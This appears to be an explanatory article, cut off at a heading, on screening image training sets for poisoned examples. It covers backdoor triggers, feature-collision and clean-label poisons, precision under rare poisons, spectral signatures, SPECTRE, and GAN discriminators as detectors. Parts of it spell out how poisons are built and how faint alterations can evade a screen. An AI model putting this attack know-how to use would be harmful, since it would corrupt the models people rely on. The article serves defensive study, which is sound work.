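# Detecting poisoned training images with outlier detection: precision, recall and supply-chain screening

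## Poisoned images, outlier scores and how a screen is graded

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An image classifier, for instance, learns to sort pictures into classes such as "cat" or "stop sign" from a training set of labelled pictures. An attacker who can add pictures to that set, or change the pictures and labels already there, can alter what the model does without modifying the model directly. A poison is a training example that an attacker has added or altered for this purpose. The poisoning rate is the share of poisons in the training set or, in some experiments, in a single class.

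Few organisations photograph and label their own training images. Most crawl the web, download public datasets, hire contractors to collect or label pictures, or buy from data vendors. These sources make up a dataset's supply chain, a term from manufacturing that *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) applied to ready-made models that developers download from one another. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) notes that ordinary computer security tries to keep outsiders away from a system, while people who build datasets ask outsiders to contribute.

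One defence is to screen the images before the final training run. A neural network processes every image, a formula scores how unusual each one looks, and the defender removes or inspects the highest scorers. How well this works depends on the kind of poison and on how rare the poisoned images are.

### A white square in the corner

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran a very small version of the attack on 8,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They randomly chose some images of digits other than zero, painted a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changed the labels to "0". They then trained ordinary classifiers on the mixture of altered and unaltered images.

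At a poisoning rate of 5% (400 images), one of these classifiers, a logistic regression, correctly classified 90.10% of untouched test digits, compared with 90.05% when trained on clean data. Its accuracy on untouched digits therefore did not reveal the poisoning. But when Khan and Abusaqer stamped the white square onto test digits other than zero, the model classified 98.6% of them as "0".

The white square is the trigger, and the learned rule "square means zero" is a backdoor. The 98.6% is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts on the trained model that produce the attacker's chosen answer. Khan and Abusaqer repeated the experiment with two other classifiers, with poisoning rates up to 20%, and with Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The attack success rate never fell below 96.7%. On MNIST, accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.15 percentage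 points.

Accuracy stays normal because the model still learns to read digits from the unpoisoned 95% of the data, and an ordinary test set contains no white squares to trigger the extra rule it learned from the poisoned images. Goldblum and colleagues explain that such a trigger is easy to learn. A seven labeled "0" contradicts the rest of the training set, and the square is the only feature of the picture that goes with its label, so the model comes to rely on the square for these images.

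Gu and colleagues, who introduced this kind of attack, had seen the same thing in neural networks. On MNIST, their backdoored networks had an error rate on clean digits at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, and gave the attacker's chosen answer on at least 99.91% of digits with the trigger. They also trained a traffic-sign detector to read stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Their attacker ran the training as well as altering the data, and so had more control than a supplier of images has. But the survey also describes later work by Chen and colleagues, who planted backdoors through the training data alone, using far fewer poisoned images.

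Compare this with cruder sabotage. Khan and Abusaqer also tried label flipping, in which they gave random images random wrong labels and used no trigger. With 20% of the labels wrong, the logistic regression lost 7 points of accuracy on MNIST, and anyone who tracks accuracy would notice. (Not every model is so obliging: a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one point at the same rate.)

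### Kinds of poison

A backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger, but the attacker has to get the trigger in front of the deployed model, for example on a road sign or in an uploaded photograph. Other attacks don't require the attacker to alter the deployed model's inputs. The attacker picks one test image in advance, such as a photograph of a particular person, and plants poisoned training images so that the model will misclassify the unaltered test image. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this targeted poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It uses "availability poisoning" for attacks that lower overall performance, as random label flips do.

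The original recipe for a targeted attack on images, by Shafahi and colleagues in 2018, goes by the name of feature collision. Say the attacker wants the target image t to come out as a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary dog photograph b and searches for a new picture x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖R(x) − R(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here R(x) is the list of numbers that a neural network computes internally for x. The first term moves the new picture's list closer to the target's. The second keeps the picture's pixels close to those of the dog photograph, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The result looks like a dog to a person, but its list is similar to the target's. A model trained to classify such pictures as dogs therefore tends to classify the target as a dog too.

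The poison looks like a dog and is labelled "dog", so it is a clean-label poison, one whose label matches what a person sees. The sevens labelled "0" are dirty-label poisons because their labels are wrong, and Goldblum and colleagues note that a person who looked through the images would probably catch them. Backdoors can also be clean-label. In a method by Turner and colleagues, the attacker takes correctly labelled images from the target class, distorts them slightly so that their ordinary content is harder to learn from, and then adds the trigger without changing the labels. The model learns to rely on the trigger instead.

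Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned images, according to NIST, but the attacker doesn't need to control the labels, which somebody else often assigns. These attacks also evade any check that only compares an image with its label.

Triggers also vary, and not all of them are small patches. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) separates patch triggers from patterns spread over the whole picture, and one trigger it tests is a Hello Kitty image blended into the photograph. A defender can search for white squares only after learning that the trigger might be one. Outlier scores are attractive because, at least in principle, they don't require the defender to know what the trigger looks like.

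### Distance in pixels and distance in representations

Screening for unusual images requires a measure of how far apart two images are. Pixel-by-pixel comparison works badly for photographs because harmless changes can produce large distances. Shifting a picture of a dog two pixels to the left changes a large share of the pixel values, although a viewer sees the same dog. An attack can also produce a very small pixel distance, since a one-pixel trigger on an MNIST digit changes only one of 784 values.

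A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers. The list an inner layer produces is the image's representation at that layer. In the MNIST network of Gu and colleagues, the layer before the output produces 512 numbers per digit. Early layers mostly respond to edges, while later ones respond to larger features that help tell the classes apart, so two dogs in different poses can have similar representations in a later layer even though their pixels have little in common.

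Backdoors give a further reason to look at representations. A network trained on poisoned data learns to detect the trigger because the trigger predicts the label so well. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer of their traffic-sign detector that became active only when the sticker was present. The activity of these neurons is part of the representation, so the representations of poisoned and clean images differ. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, tested whether using representations is necessary on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their outlier score picked out poisons when they computed it from later layers of the network, but when they computed the same kind of score from the raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

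Filtering on raw pixels can sometimes work. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested a simple linear classifier that told MNIST sevens from ones, using poisons crafted to do as much damage as possible. Adding poisons amounting to 20% of the training data raised the error rate from 3.7% to 39.1%, and a filter based on pixel distances brought it back down to about 7%. But the attack put no limit on how strange the poisons could look, and they lay far from any genuine digit. Randomly flipped labels were much harder for the filter to catch, because those poisons were ordinary digits that sat closer to the rest. The filter's success is therefore limited to small grey images and undisguised poisons, which agrees with the survey's view that raw inputs suffice only in simple settings.

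### The screening procedure

Most of these defences follow the same sequence. The defender first computes a representation of every image in the dataset, using either a network trained on the suspect data itself, as Tran and colleagues did, or one trained elsewhere.

An outlier score measures how far an image lies from the images it is compared with. Usually the screen compares images that share a label, such as "bird", because a plane labelled "bird" is odd among birds but normal in the dataset as a whole. Many formulas can produce this score. Paudice and colleagues tried the distance to the nearest of 20 examples drawn at random from a reference set, a small set of examples that someone has already verified.

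The defender then sets a threshold and flags every image that scores above it. Paudice and colleagues scored trusted data and set the threshold at a percentile of those scores. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of clean images should be flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more poisoned images but also more clean ones, and raising it does the reverse. Every threshold involves this trade-off unless the scores of poisoned and clean images don't overlap.

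This way of choosing a threshold requires a trustworthy reference set. Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025) point out in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* that a clean dataset may be hard to obtain in practice, and that an attacker may have corrupted the reference set too. The alternative is to flag a fixed number of the highest-scoring images, which requires guessing how many are poisoned.

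Finally, the defender deletes the flagged images or has people review them, then trains a new model on the remaining data. If the scoring network learned from the suspect data, the defender has to train the new model from scratch, because the scoring network may already contain the backdoor. Poisoned images that remain in the data are called residual poisons. Whether a few of them can restore the backdoor depends on the attack.

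NIST cautions that outlier detection works better when poisoned images make up a relatively large part of the training data, and less well against stealthy attacks that use few.

### Four counts and three ratios

Every image is either poisoned or clean, and the screen either flags it or doesn't, which gives four counts. The table shows these counts for a hypothetical dataset of 1,000,000 images, 100 of which are poisoned.

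| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of poisons that the screen flags (95 out of 100, or 95%). The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags (9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%). Each is calculated from a single row of the table. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisons (95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%), so it is calculated from a column.

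If 1 in 10,000 images is poisoned, more than 99% of the images a screen flags will be clean, even if it catches 95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags only 1% of the clean ones.

The general formula takes one step. Call the recall r, the false positive rate f, the poisoning rate p and the number of images N. There are pN poisons, and the screen flags r·pN of them. There are (1 − p)N clean images, and it flags f·(1 − p)N of those. Divide the flagged poisons by everything flagged, and N cancels:

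precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

When p is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so improving the recall barely raises the precision. In the example, raising r to 100% while f stays at 1% would lift the precision from 0.94% to 0.99%. Halving the false positive rate instead would nearly double the precision. For half the flagged images to be poisons, the screen could raise only 95 false alarms among 999,900 clean images, or about one in 10,500.

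The same formula shows why laboratory results can mislead. With recall still at 95% and the false positive rate at 1%, precision is 83% when poisons make up 5% of the data, a common rate in experiments. It falls to 49% at a poisoning rate of 1%, to 9% at 0.1%, and to the 0.9% of the example at one in ten thousand. The detector is equally good in every case, and precision falls only because poisons are rarer.

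Security engineers faced this problem long before anyone screened images. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from real break-ins. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore the alarms if precision were much lower.

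The harm from low precision depends on what happens to the flagged images. If people review them at ten seconds each, the 10,094 flagged images would take 28 hours. Only about one in 106 would be poisoned, and reviewers might miss it if its label is correct and its trigger is too faint to see. If the defender deletes every flagged image without review, the project loses 1% of its dataset, which many projects can tolerate. But the clean images deleted would be unusual ones, such as rare breeds and odd camera angles, which the model may need.

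The attack depends on the number of poisons left after deletion, so the percentage of clean images is a poor measure of the screen. Here, 989,906 images remain and 5 of them are poisons, which makes the dataset 99.9995% clean. It was already 99.99% clean before the screen, even though it was poisoned.

These calculations require knowing which images are poisons. In an experiment, the researchers planted the poisons themselves, so they can fill in the whole table. On a real dataset, the defender sees only the bottom row, the totals of flagged and unflagged images. The defender can use a reference set to estimate the false positive rate, but has no comparable way to estimate recall, because recall depends on what the attacker did.

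### What AUC leaves out

Recall and false positive rate both change with the threshold, so researchers often summarise a detector with AUC (also written AUROC), which doesn't depend on a single threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poison scores higher than a randomly chosen clean image. This equals the share of all poison-clean pairs in which the poison has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots recall against false positive rate as the threshold falls.

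The screen in the million-image example must have a high AUC, even though its precision is only 0.9% at the threshold that gives 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Lowering that threshold can only flag more images, so recall stays at 95% or more as the false positive rate rises from 1% to 100%. The area under the ROC curve is therefore at least 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.94.

The two numbers can coexist because AUC depends on the proportion of clean images wrongly flagged, while a reviewer's workload depends on how many there are. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, confirm that AUC stays the same however rare the anomalies become, and note that a large number of false positives may barely raise the false positive rate when clean examples are plentiful. They also repeatedly scored data at random. The AUC averaged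 0.5, as expected, but where it varied most a single run could reach about 0.75, so a middling AUC from one test may reflect only chance.

Two rankings with the same high AUC can differ greatly in how many clean images a reviewer must check before finding a poisoned one. Suppose the AUC is 0.999 on the same million images, 100 of which are poisoned. In one possible ranking, 99 of the poisons score higher than every clean image and the last scores lower than a tenth of the clean images. A reviewer who starts from the top then finds 99 poisons in the first 99 images. In another, all 100 poisons score just below the same 1,000 unusual but clean images, so the reviewer checks 1,000 clean images before reaching the first poison.

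Some researchers instead use the area under the precision-recall curve because they think it suits rare events better. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that it is better in general. A defender can largely avoid this dispute because a working screen uses only one threshold. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026), a study of fault detection, compares detectors at a fixed target false positive rate as well as by AUC. Once defenders know the recall at such a fixed rate, they can use the precision formula to calculate how large the review pile would be, and what share of it would be poisoned, for any assumed poisoning rate.

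## Spectral signatures on CIFAR-10: a defence that worked with poisons left in

When Tran and colleagues published their defence in 2018, they knew of no other that worked against backdoors. It takes a few lines of linear algebra, and researchers still use it as a baseline, though it is now mostly of historical interest because newer attacks often get past it. One of the original experiments is still relevant to any screening method, because the attack failed even though the defence missed 57 of the 250 poisons.

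The attacker in these experiments is like an outside data supplier, who contributes images and may know how the customer will train the model, but doesn't train it. In one example, the attacker takes photographs of aeroplanes, turns one pixel near the bottom right grey, and adds them to the training set with the label "bird". The pixel could pass for a bit of cloud. The "bird" class then contains 5,000 birds and a few hundred aeroplanes.

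### Scoring images along one direction

The defence works through the dataset one class at a time.

1. Train a network on the suspect data, poisons included.
2. Pick a class and compute the representation R(x) of every image with that label, using a late layer.
3. Average these representations to get R̄, and subtract R̄ from each one, so that the class is centred on zero.
4. Find the direction v along which the centred representations vary most. (If they form the rows of a matrix, v is the matrix's top right singular vector.)
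5. Give each image the outlier score τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², the square of its position along v.
6. Delete the highest-scoring images. The number to delete is 1.5 times the largest number of poisons the defender expects.
7. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The defender needs no reference set.

Step 4 contains most of the idea. Bird images differ from one another in many ways, so their representations form a cloud with some spread in every direction. A group of poisons off to one side stretches the cloud towards itself. If poisons make up a share ε of the class, and Δ is the difference between the average representations of the poisons and the clean images, the poisons add ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line that joins the two averages. If this is large compared with the natural spread of the clean images, v points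 roughly along that line and the poisons get high scores.

Tran and colleagues saw this stretching in their data. The top singular value of a class measures its spread along v. Adding the aeroplanes raised this value for the bird class from 1,194 to 1,613, while the next largest singular value rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Adding cars labelled "cat" raised the top value for the cat class from 1,017 to 1,884.

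They also tried simpler scores on the same representations, such as the overall length of each list of numbers or its position along a random direction. These scores overlapped too much between poisoned and clean images to be useful. A likely reason is that a representation contains thousands of numbers, and the ordinary differences between birds, added up over all of them, hide the one difference that separates poisoned images from clean ones.

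### Why rare poisons are harder to find

The paper includes a lemma that gives a condition under which the score must work. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the clean representations, and also of the poisoned ones, in any direction. The lemma requires that

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If the squared distance between the average poison and the average clean image is at least 6σ² divided by the poisons' share of the class, there is a cut-off t that nearly separates the two groups. Less than a fraction ε of the clean images lie farther than t from the class average along v, and less than a fraction ε of the poisons lie closer.

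The required distance grows as poisons become rarer, from about 7.7σ at ε = 10% to about 11σ at 5%, 24σ at 1%, and 77σ at 0.1%.

Poisons are harder to detect when they are rare, for two reasons. The direction v follows the variance, and poisons add variance in proportion to their number, so a smaller group has to lie farther out before v turns towards it. The defender can also delete fewer images. A cut-off with a few hundred clean images beyond it is tolerable when a class contains 500 poisons, but when it contains only 5, the clean images would far outnumber them. The cut-off therefore has to move outwards, and the poisons have to lie beyond it. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at most σ²/t² of the clean images lie farther than t from their own average. For this bound to fall to ε, t has to grow to σ/√ε.

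This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality holds for clouds of any shape, and most clouds have far fewer distant points than it allows, so the score can succeed at smaller distances. Tran and colleagues call the constants somewhat arbitrary. The lemma also assumes the distance, so experiments are needed to test whether a trained network moves the poisons that far.

Even when the condition holds, precision may be as low as about 50%. The condition allows fewer than a share ε of the clean images beyond the cut-off, but that can be nearly as many images as there are poisons.

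### What happened to the poisons that stayed

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisons to one class, the target, which is 5% or 10% of that class but only about 0.5% or 1% of the whole dataset. The trigger was a single pixel, a small X or a small L, and in most experiments they chose its position and colour at random. To measure the attack success rate, they put the trigger on 1,000 test images from the class the poisons came from and counted how many the network assigned to the target class.

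In the table, "before" and "after" are the attack success rates before the screen and after retraining. The "clean model" column shows how often a network trained on unpoisoned data makes the same mistake. Some classes appear twice because the attacker used different source images.

| Target class | Clean model | 250 poisons: before | Left | After | 500 poisons: before | Left | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
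| Bird (aeroplanes) | 1.2% | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
| Cat (cars) | 0.1% | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| Dog | 0.0% | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 94.3% | 1 | 0.0% |
| Horse | 0.8% | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% |
| Cat | 8.0% | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 99.1% | 0 | 8.2% |
| Deer | 1.0% | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% |
| Frog | 0.3% | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% |
| Bird (trucks) | 0.0% | 97.9% | 0 | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0 | 0.5% |

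The top row with 250 poisons is unusual because the defence worked even though the screen caught only 193 of them, a recall of 77%. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The retrained network classified 20 of the 1,000 aeroplanes with a grey pixel as birds, compared with 12 for a network that had never seen a poison.

The gap between 20 and 12 is probably not a trace of the backdoor, or at least the experiment can't show that it is. In another deer experiment, only one poison stayed in the data, and the retrained network still had a rate of 2.6%, against 1.1% for the clean model. Training runs differ by about that much.

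So the 57 remaining poisons, about 1.2% of the remaining bird class, were too few for the attack to work. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, ran a similar one-pixel attack without a defence and varied the number of poisons. The attack succeeded 89% of the time with 250 poisons, 33% with 62, 7.5% with 31 and 0.1% with 15. A network seems to need a minimum number of examples to learn a backdoor of this type.

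That doesn't fully explain the bird row, since 57 is close to 62 but 2% is far below 33%. The different triggers and classes may explain the gap. The 57 were also the lowest-scoring poisons, those in which the trigger had changed the representation least, and a network may learn less from them. Tran and colleagues didn't test this.

The aeroplane attack was also weak before any screening. Its success rate was 74.2%, and Tran and colleagues count a backdoor as successfully learned only when that rate reaches about 90%. Their appendix lists 18 experiments with 250 poisons each. The screen missed 116 of the 4,500 poisons, 113 of them in the six experiments where the attack had succeeded less than 90% of the time. In each of the other twelve experiments, it missed at most one.

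In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with other attacks and detectors. They measured how strongly a trigger changes the activity of the neurons most sensitive to it, and this had a correlation of 0.71 with the detectors' AUC. A network that has barely learned the trigger responds weakly to it, so the poisons' representations stay close to the clean ones. Some strong attacks escape detection too.

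Tran and colleagues also tested whether the larger natural spread of a varied class would hide poisons. They merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added cars that carried a trigger and the label "pets". The screen removed every poison in all eight runs. In this network's representations, cats and dogs evidently have more in common with each other than either has with a car that carries a trigger.

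### What the screen threw away

The defender doesn't know which class the attacker has targeted, so the procedure deletes images from all ten. With the expected number of poisons set at 250, it deletes 375 images per class, or 3,750 in total. In the bird experiment, 193 of these would be poisons, a precision of about 5%. The other 3,557 would be clean images, about 7% of the clean images in the dataset.

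Within the bird class alone, the precision is 193 out of 375, or about 51%. The screen is fairly good at picking out poisons in a class that contains them, but nine tenths of the images it deletes come from classes without any.

Better outlier scores could not have raised precision much. If the screen had caught all 250 poisons, precision would still have been only 250 out of 3,750, or 6.7%. For a dataset with K classes, one of which contains poisons, precision can be at most 1/(1.5 × K). With 1,000 classes, at most one deleted image in 1,500 would be a poison.

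The loss of clean images is easy to overlook, because the retrained network in the bird experiment classified 92.64% of untouched test images correctly, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on clean data. But in an unpoisoned class, v points along whatever natural feature varies most, so the procedure deletes the images in which that feature is most pronounced. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) makes the more general objection that, without strong assumptions about the data, a trigger cannot be distinguished from a feature that was already there. Its example is the tennis ball, which works as a ready-made trigger in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, though no attacker put it there. The spectral score relies on one such assumption, that the poisons differ from the clean images in a class more than the clean images differ from one another.

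A real defender also has to guess the expected number of poisons in step 6. Suppose the guess is 100 and the true number is 250. The procedure deletes 150 images from the target class, so at least 100 poisons stay, however good the scores are. With a cautious guess of 1,000, it deletes 1,500 images from every class, or 30% of the dataset. If nobody has poisoned the data, the procedure deletes just as many images, all of them clean.

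### SPECTRE: rescaling the cloud first

Hayase and colleagues reran the spectral score on an attack that closely followed the 2018 design, with trucks labelled "deer" and a trigger pixel taken from the original paper. Their own method, SPECTRE, builds on the same score.

| Poisons added | Attack success, no defence | Spectral score: caught | Attack success after | SPECTRE: caught | Attack success after |
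|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% | 30 | 0.0% |

With 500 poisons, the old score missed only 29, and the attack still failed, as it had in the bird experiment. With 250, the score caught only 41%, although Tran and colleagues had caught at least 249 of 250 in both of their deer experiments. The network was of the same type, so recall must depend a good deal on the source images and other details, and the figure from one such experiment is a poor guide to the next.

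With 125 poisons, the screen caught none of them, and the attack success rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4%. Deleting clean deer images raised the poisons' share of the class only from about 2.4% to 2.5%. Hayase and colleagues trained one network per setting, so much of the rise in attack success may be chance, but the result does show that the screen gave no protection.

The score failed because v is the direction in which the representations vary most, and the poisons did not stand out in that direction. The representations of deer might, for example, vary a lot with the size of the animal and very little in some other respect. Poisons can lie far outside the normal range in that other respect and still add less variance than size does. Then v follows size, and the poisons get ordinary scores because their size is not unusual. Hayase and colleagues found that the direction that separates poisons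 from clean images tends to be one in which the representations vary little.

Their remedy is to rescale the representations so that the clean images have the same spread in every direction, an operation called whitening. If μ̂ is the estimated average of the clean representations h and Σ̂ is their estimated covariance (a matrix that records the spread in every direction), the whitened representation is

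h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂)

After whitening, the size of the animal no longer dominates, and a group that is unusual in any respect stands out.

The defender needs the covariance of the clean images but doesn't know which ones are clean. The covariance of the whole class works poorly because it includes the poisons, so whitening with it shrinks the direction in which they stand out. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which repeatedly discards points too extreme for a bell-shaped cloud and recalculates until the rest look regular. In an experiment with 125 poisons, SPECTRE detected 124 with the robust estimate, compared with 51 when the images were whitened with the ordinary covariance.

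The number of images the robust estimator needs grows with the square of the length of the representation, which here is 4,096 numbers, while each class has only about 5,000 images. So SPECTRE first compresses the representations to a small number, k, of the directions with the most variance. Recall depends heavily on k. With k fixed at 20, it dropped to zero on at least one attack, and with k fixed at 100 it dropped to 4%. Hayase and colleagues try many values and keep the one that gives the class the highest average outlier score, reasoning that successful whitening makes poisons conspicuous. With this rule, the worst recall in the same set of attacks was 87%.

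The last change concerns the score itself. If the poisons differ from the clean images in several directions at once, their position along the top one isn't enough, but if they differ in only one, the total length of h̃ adds noise from all the others. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score:

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened representations, poisons included, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue, I is the identity matrix, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. Q gives more weight to directions with more variance, and α controls how much more. At α = 0, every direction counts equally. As α grows without limit, only the top direction counts, and the score becomes the 2018 score applied to whitened data. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. In the experiment with 500 poisons, that setting removed all of them,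 while scoring by the top direction alone missed 118.

SPECTRE also predicts which class the attacker has targeted by picking the one with the highest average score. The prediction was correct for every attack with a success rate above 33%. The defender then deletes images from one class instead of ten, which raises precision. In the experiment with 250 poisons, 249 of the 375 deleted images (66%) were poisons. SPECTRE still needs an estimate of the number of poisons, and it would delete images from a clean dataset too, because some class always has the highest average.

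Hayase and colleagues also tested less conspicuous triggers, including faint stripes across the whole picture. With 125 striped poisons, the attack succeeded 91% of the time, yet the 2018 score caught none of them. Activation clustering, a rival defence that sorts representations into two groups, caught 16, and SPECTRE caught 123. In another attack, each poison carried one of three pixels, and the attacker used all three together on the deployed model. With 500 of these poisons, the 2018 score caught 147 and SPECTRE caught 486.

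The appendix to the SPECTRE paper lists exceptions to its claim that the defence removes the backdoor completely. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks with other pairs of classes. With the one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE always caught at least 118 of 125 poisons. With the three-pixel trigger and 125 poisons, it caught fewer than 50 in five of the nine pairs listed, including two where it caught none. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges poisons and clean images at an earlier layer than the one they inspected.

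The 57 poisons left in the bird class were harmless, but other results in the same appendix show that leftover poisons can still make an attack work. When the poisons were aeroplanes with the three-pixel trigger, labelled "truck", SPECTRE left 126 of 500 in the data, and the attack still succeeded 58% of the time after retraining. With frogs labelled "bird", it left 200, and the attack succeeded 5% of the time.

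Both methods now serve mainly as baselines, with uneven results. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisons. It caught on average 86% of poisons on CIFAR-10, though only 38% for one attack, and about 66% on two collections with more classes. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the 2018 score caught 93% of patch-trigger poisons on CIFAR-10 but 12% for a newer clean-label attack. It caught 0.1% of the patch poisons once the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. A rerun of the 2018 score in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) gave an AUC of about 0.545, close to chance.

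## One-class discriminators on handwritten digits: choosing the threshold

The spectral methods learn from the suspect dataset and require a guess at the number of poisoned images. A defender who has some verified images can instead train a detector on clean images of a single class and flag any new image that scores as unlike that class. This avoids the guess and keeps the suspect data out of the detector's training, but the defender must choose a threshold. A small experiment by Smutny (2025) on the MNIST digits shows how much the detector's results depend on that threshold.

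The detector is one half of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives a mixture of genuine and generated images and learns to tell them apart. Most people who train a GAN want the generator, but Smutny kept the discriminator. He trained one GAN per digit on 1,000 clean images of that digit, then used the discriminator's output as a confidence score for new images. A high score means the image looks genuine, so the screen flags images that score below the threshold.

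Discriminators usually squeeze their output into the range from 0 to 1 as a final step. In trials, they often gave nearly every image a score of 0.99, mislabelled or not. Smutny removed that step so that the scores would spread out, which matters when choosing a threshold.

*Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes an earlier defence that used GANs to generate extra clean examples from a trusted dataset and set its threshold from them. The paper criticises such detectors for relying on purely clean data and usually handling only one type of attack.

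### Mislabelled digits

In the first test, each detector scored 500 images of its own digit and 4,500 images of other digits mislabeled as that digit. The detector for 0 gave genuine zeros clearly higher scores than everything else, so a threshold between the two groups would work. The detector for 5 separated the groups less cleanly, which was the most common result. The detector for 4 gave 1s and 9s higher scores than genuine 4s.

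No threshold works for that last case, because any cut-off that catches most of the 9s also flags most of the 4s. The discriminator was trained to separate genuine 4s from a generator's imperfect ones, without any 9s. A neatly written 9 has much the same strokes as a 4 and none of the generator's flaws.

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, studied a similar failure in autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. The error in the rebuilt image serves as the outlier score. An autoencoder trained on 4s, 5s and 7s had learned a wider range of shapes than those three digits, so it also rebuilt 1s accurately and scored them as normal. Training the autoencoder to reject deliberately disturbed digits, along with adding a second network and some other changes, raised the AUC from 0.893 to 0.929.

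The difficulty with 4s depends partly on the detector. *OCGAN* (2019) reports an AUC of 0.894 on this digit for AnoGAN, the earlier GAN method that Smutny started from, and 0.975 for its own method, which searches for badly generated images and trains on them. A detector with an AUC of 0.975 could still do poorly against one digit, because the figure pools all nine digits other than 4. If all the errors came from one of them, the AUC for that digit would be only about 0.78.

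### Altered digits and the calibrated threshold

The second test used clean-label poisons. Each detector scored 2,000 images of its own digit, half of them altered by a pattern of strength ε (epsilon). Smutny credits a tool that implements the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises a classifier's error.

With the threshold at zero, the detectors found hardly any altered images until ε reached about 0.1. Smutny then set the threshold to the average score of a separate set of clean images of the same digit. With this threshold, the detectors found all 1,000 altered images at an ε of about 0.2 for some digits and 0.3 for the rest.

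Setting the threshold at the average score of clean images should produce about 500 false alarms among the 1,000 clean images. If the scores are spread evenly around their average, half fall below it. If they are lopsided but still follow a log-concave distribution (a large family of single-peaked curves that includes the bell curve), between 37% and 63% fall below it. The number of false alarms stays the same at every ε because the clean images don't change.

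Half of the images in this test are poisons. When the screen catches every poison, its precision is about 67% (1,000 of 1,500 flagged images). If only 1% of the images were poisons, precision would be 2%.

A threshold at the average also makes the detector look better on faint alterations than it is. The detector still flags about half of the images whose alterations are too weak to change the score, the same rate as for clean images. Recall is evidence of detection only where it exceeds the false positive rate, which here is about 50%.

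Even faint alterations can do damage. Smutny trained a small classifier on data with varying numbers of altered images, averaging three runs for each setting. As the number of poisons increased, the attack success rate rose and accuracy fell, even at an ε of 0.01. No detector found every poison until ε reached 0.2, so an attacker who knows about the screen can use alterations that are strong enough to do damage but faint enough that the screen may miss them.

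### Stricter thresholds

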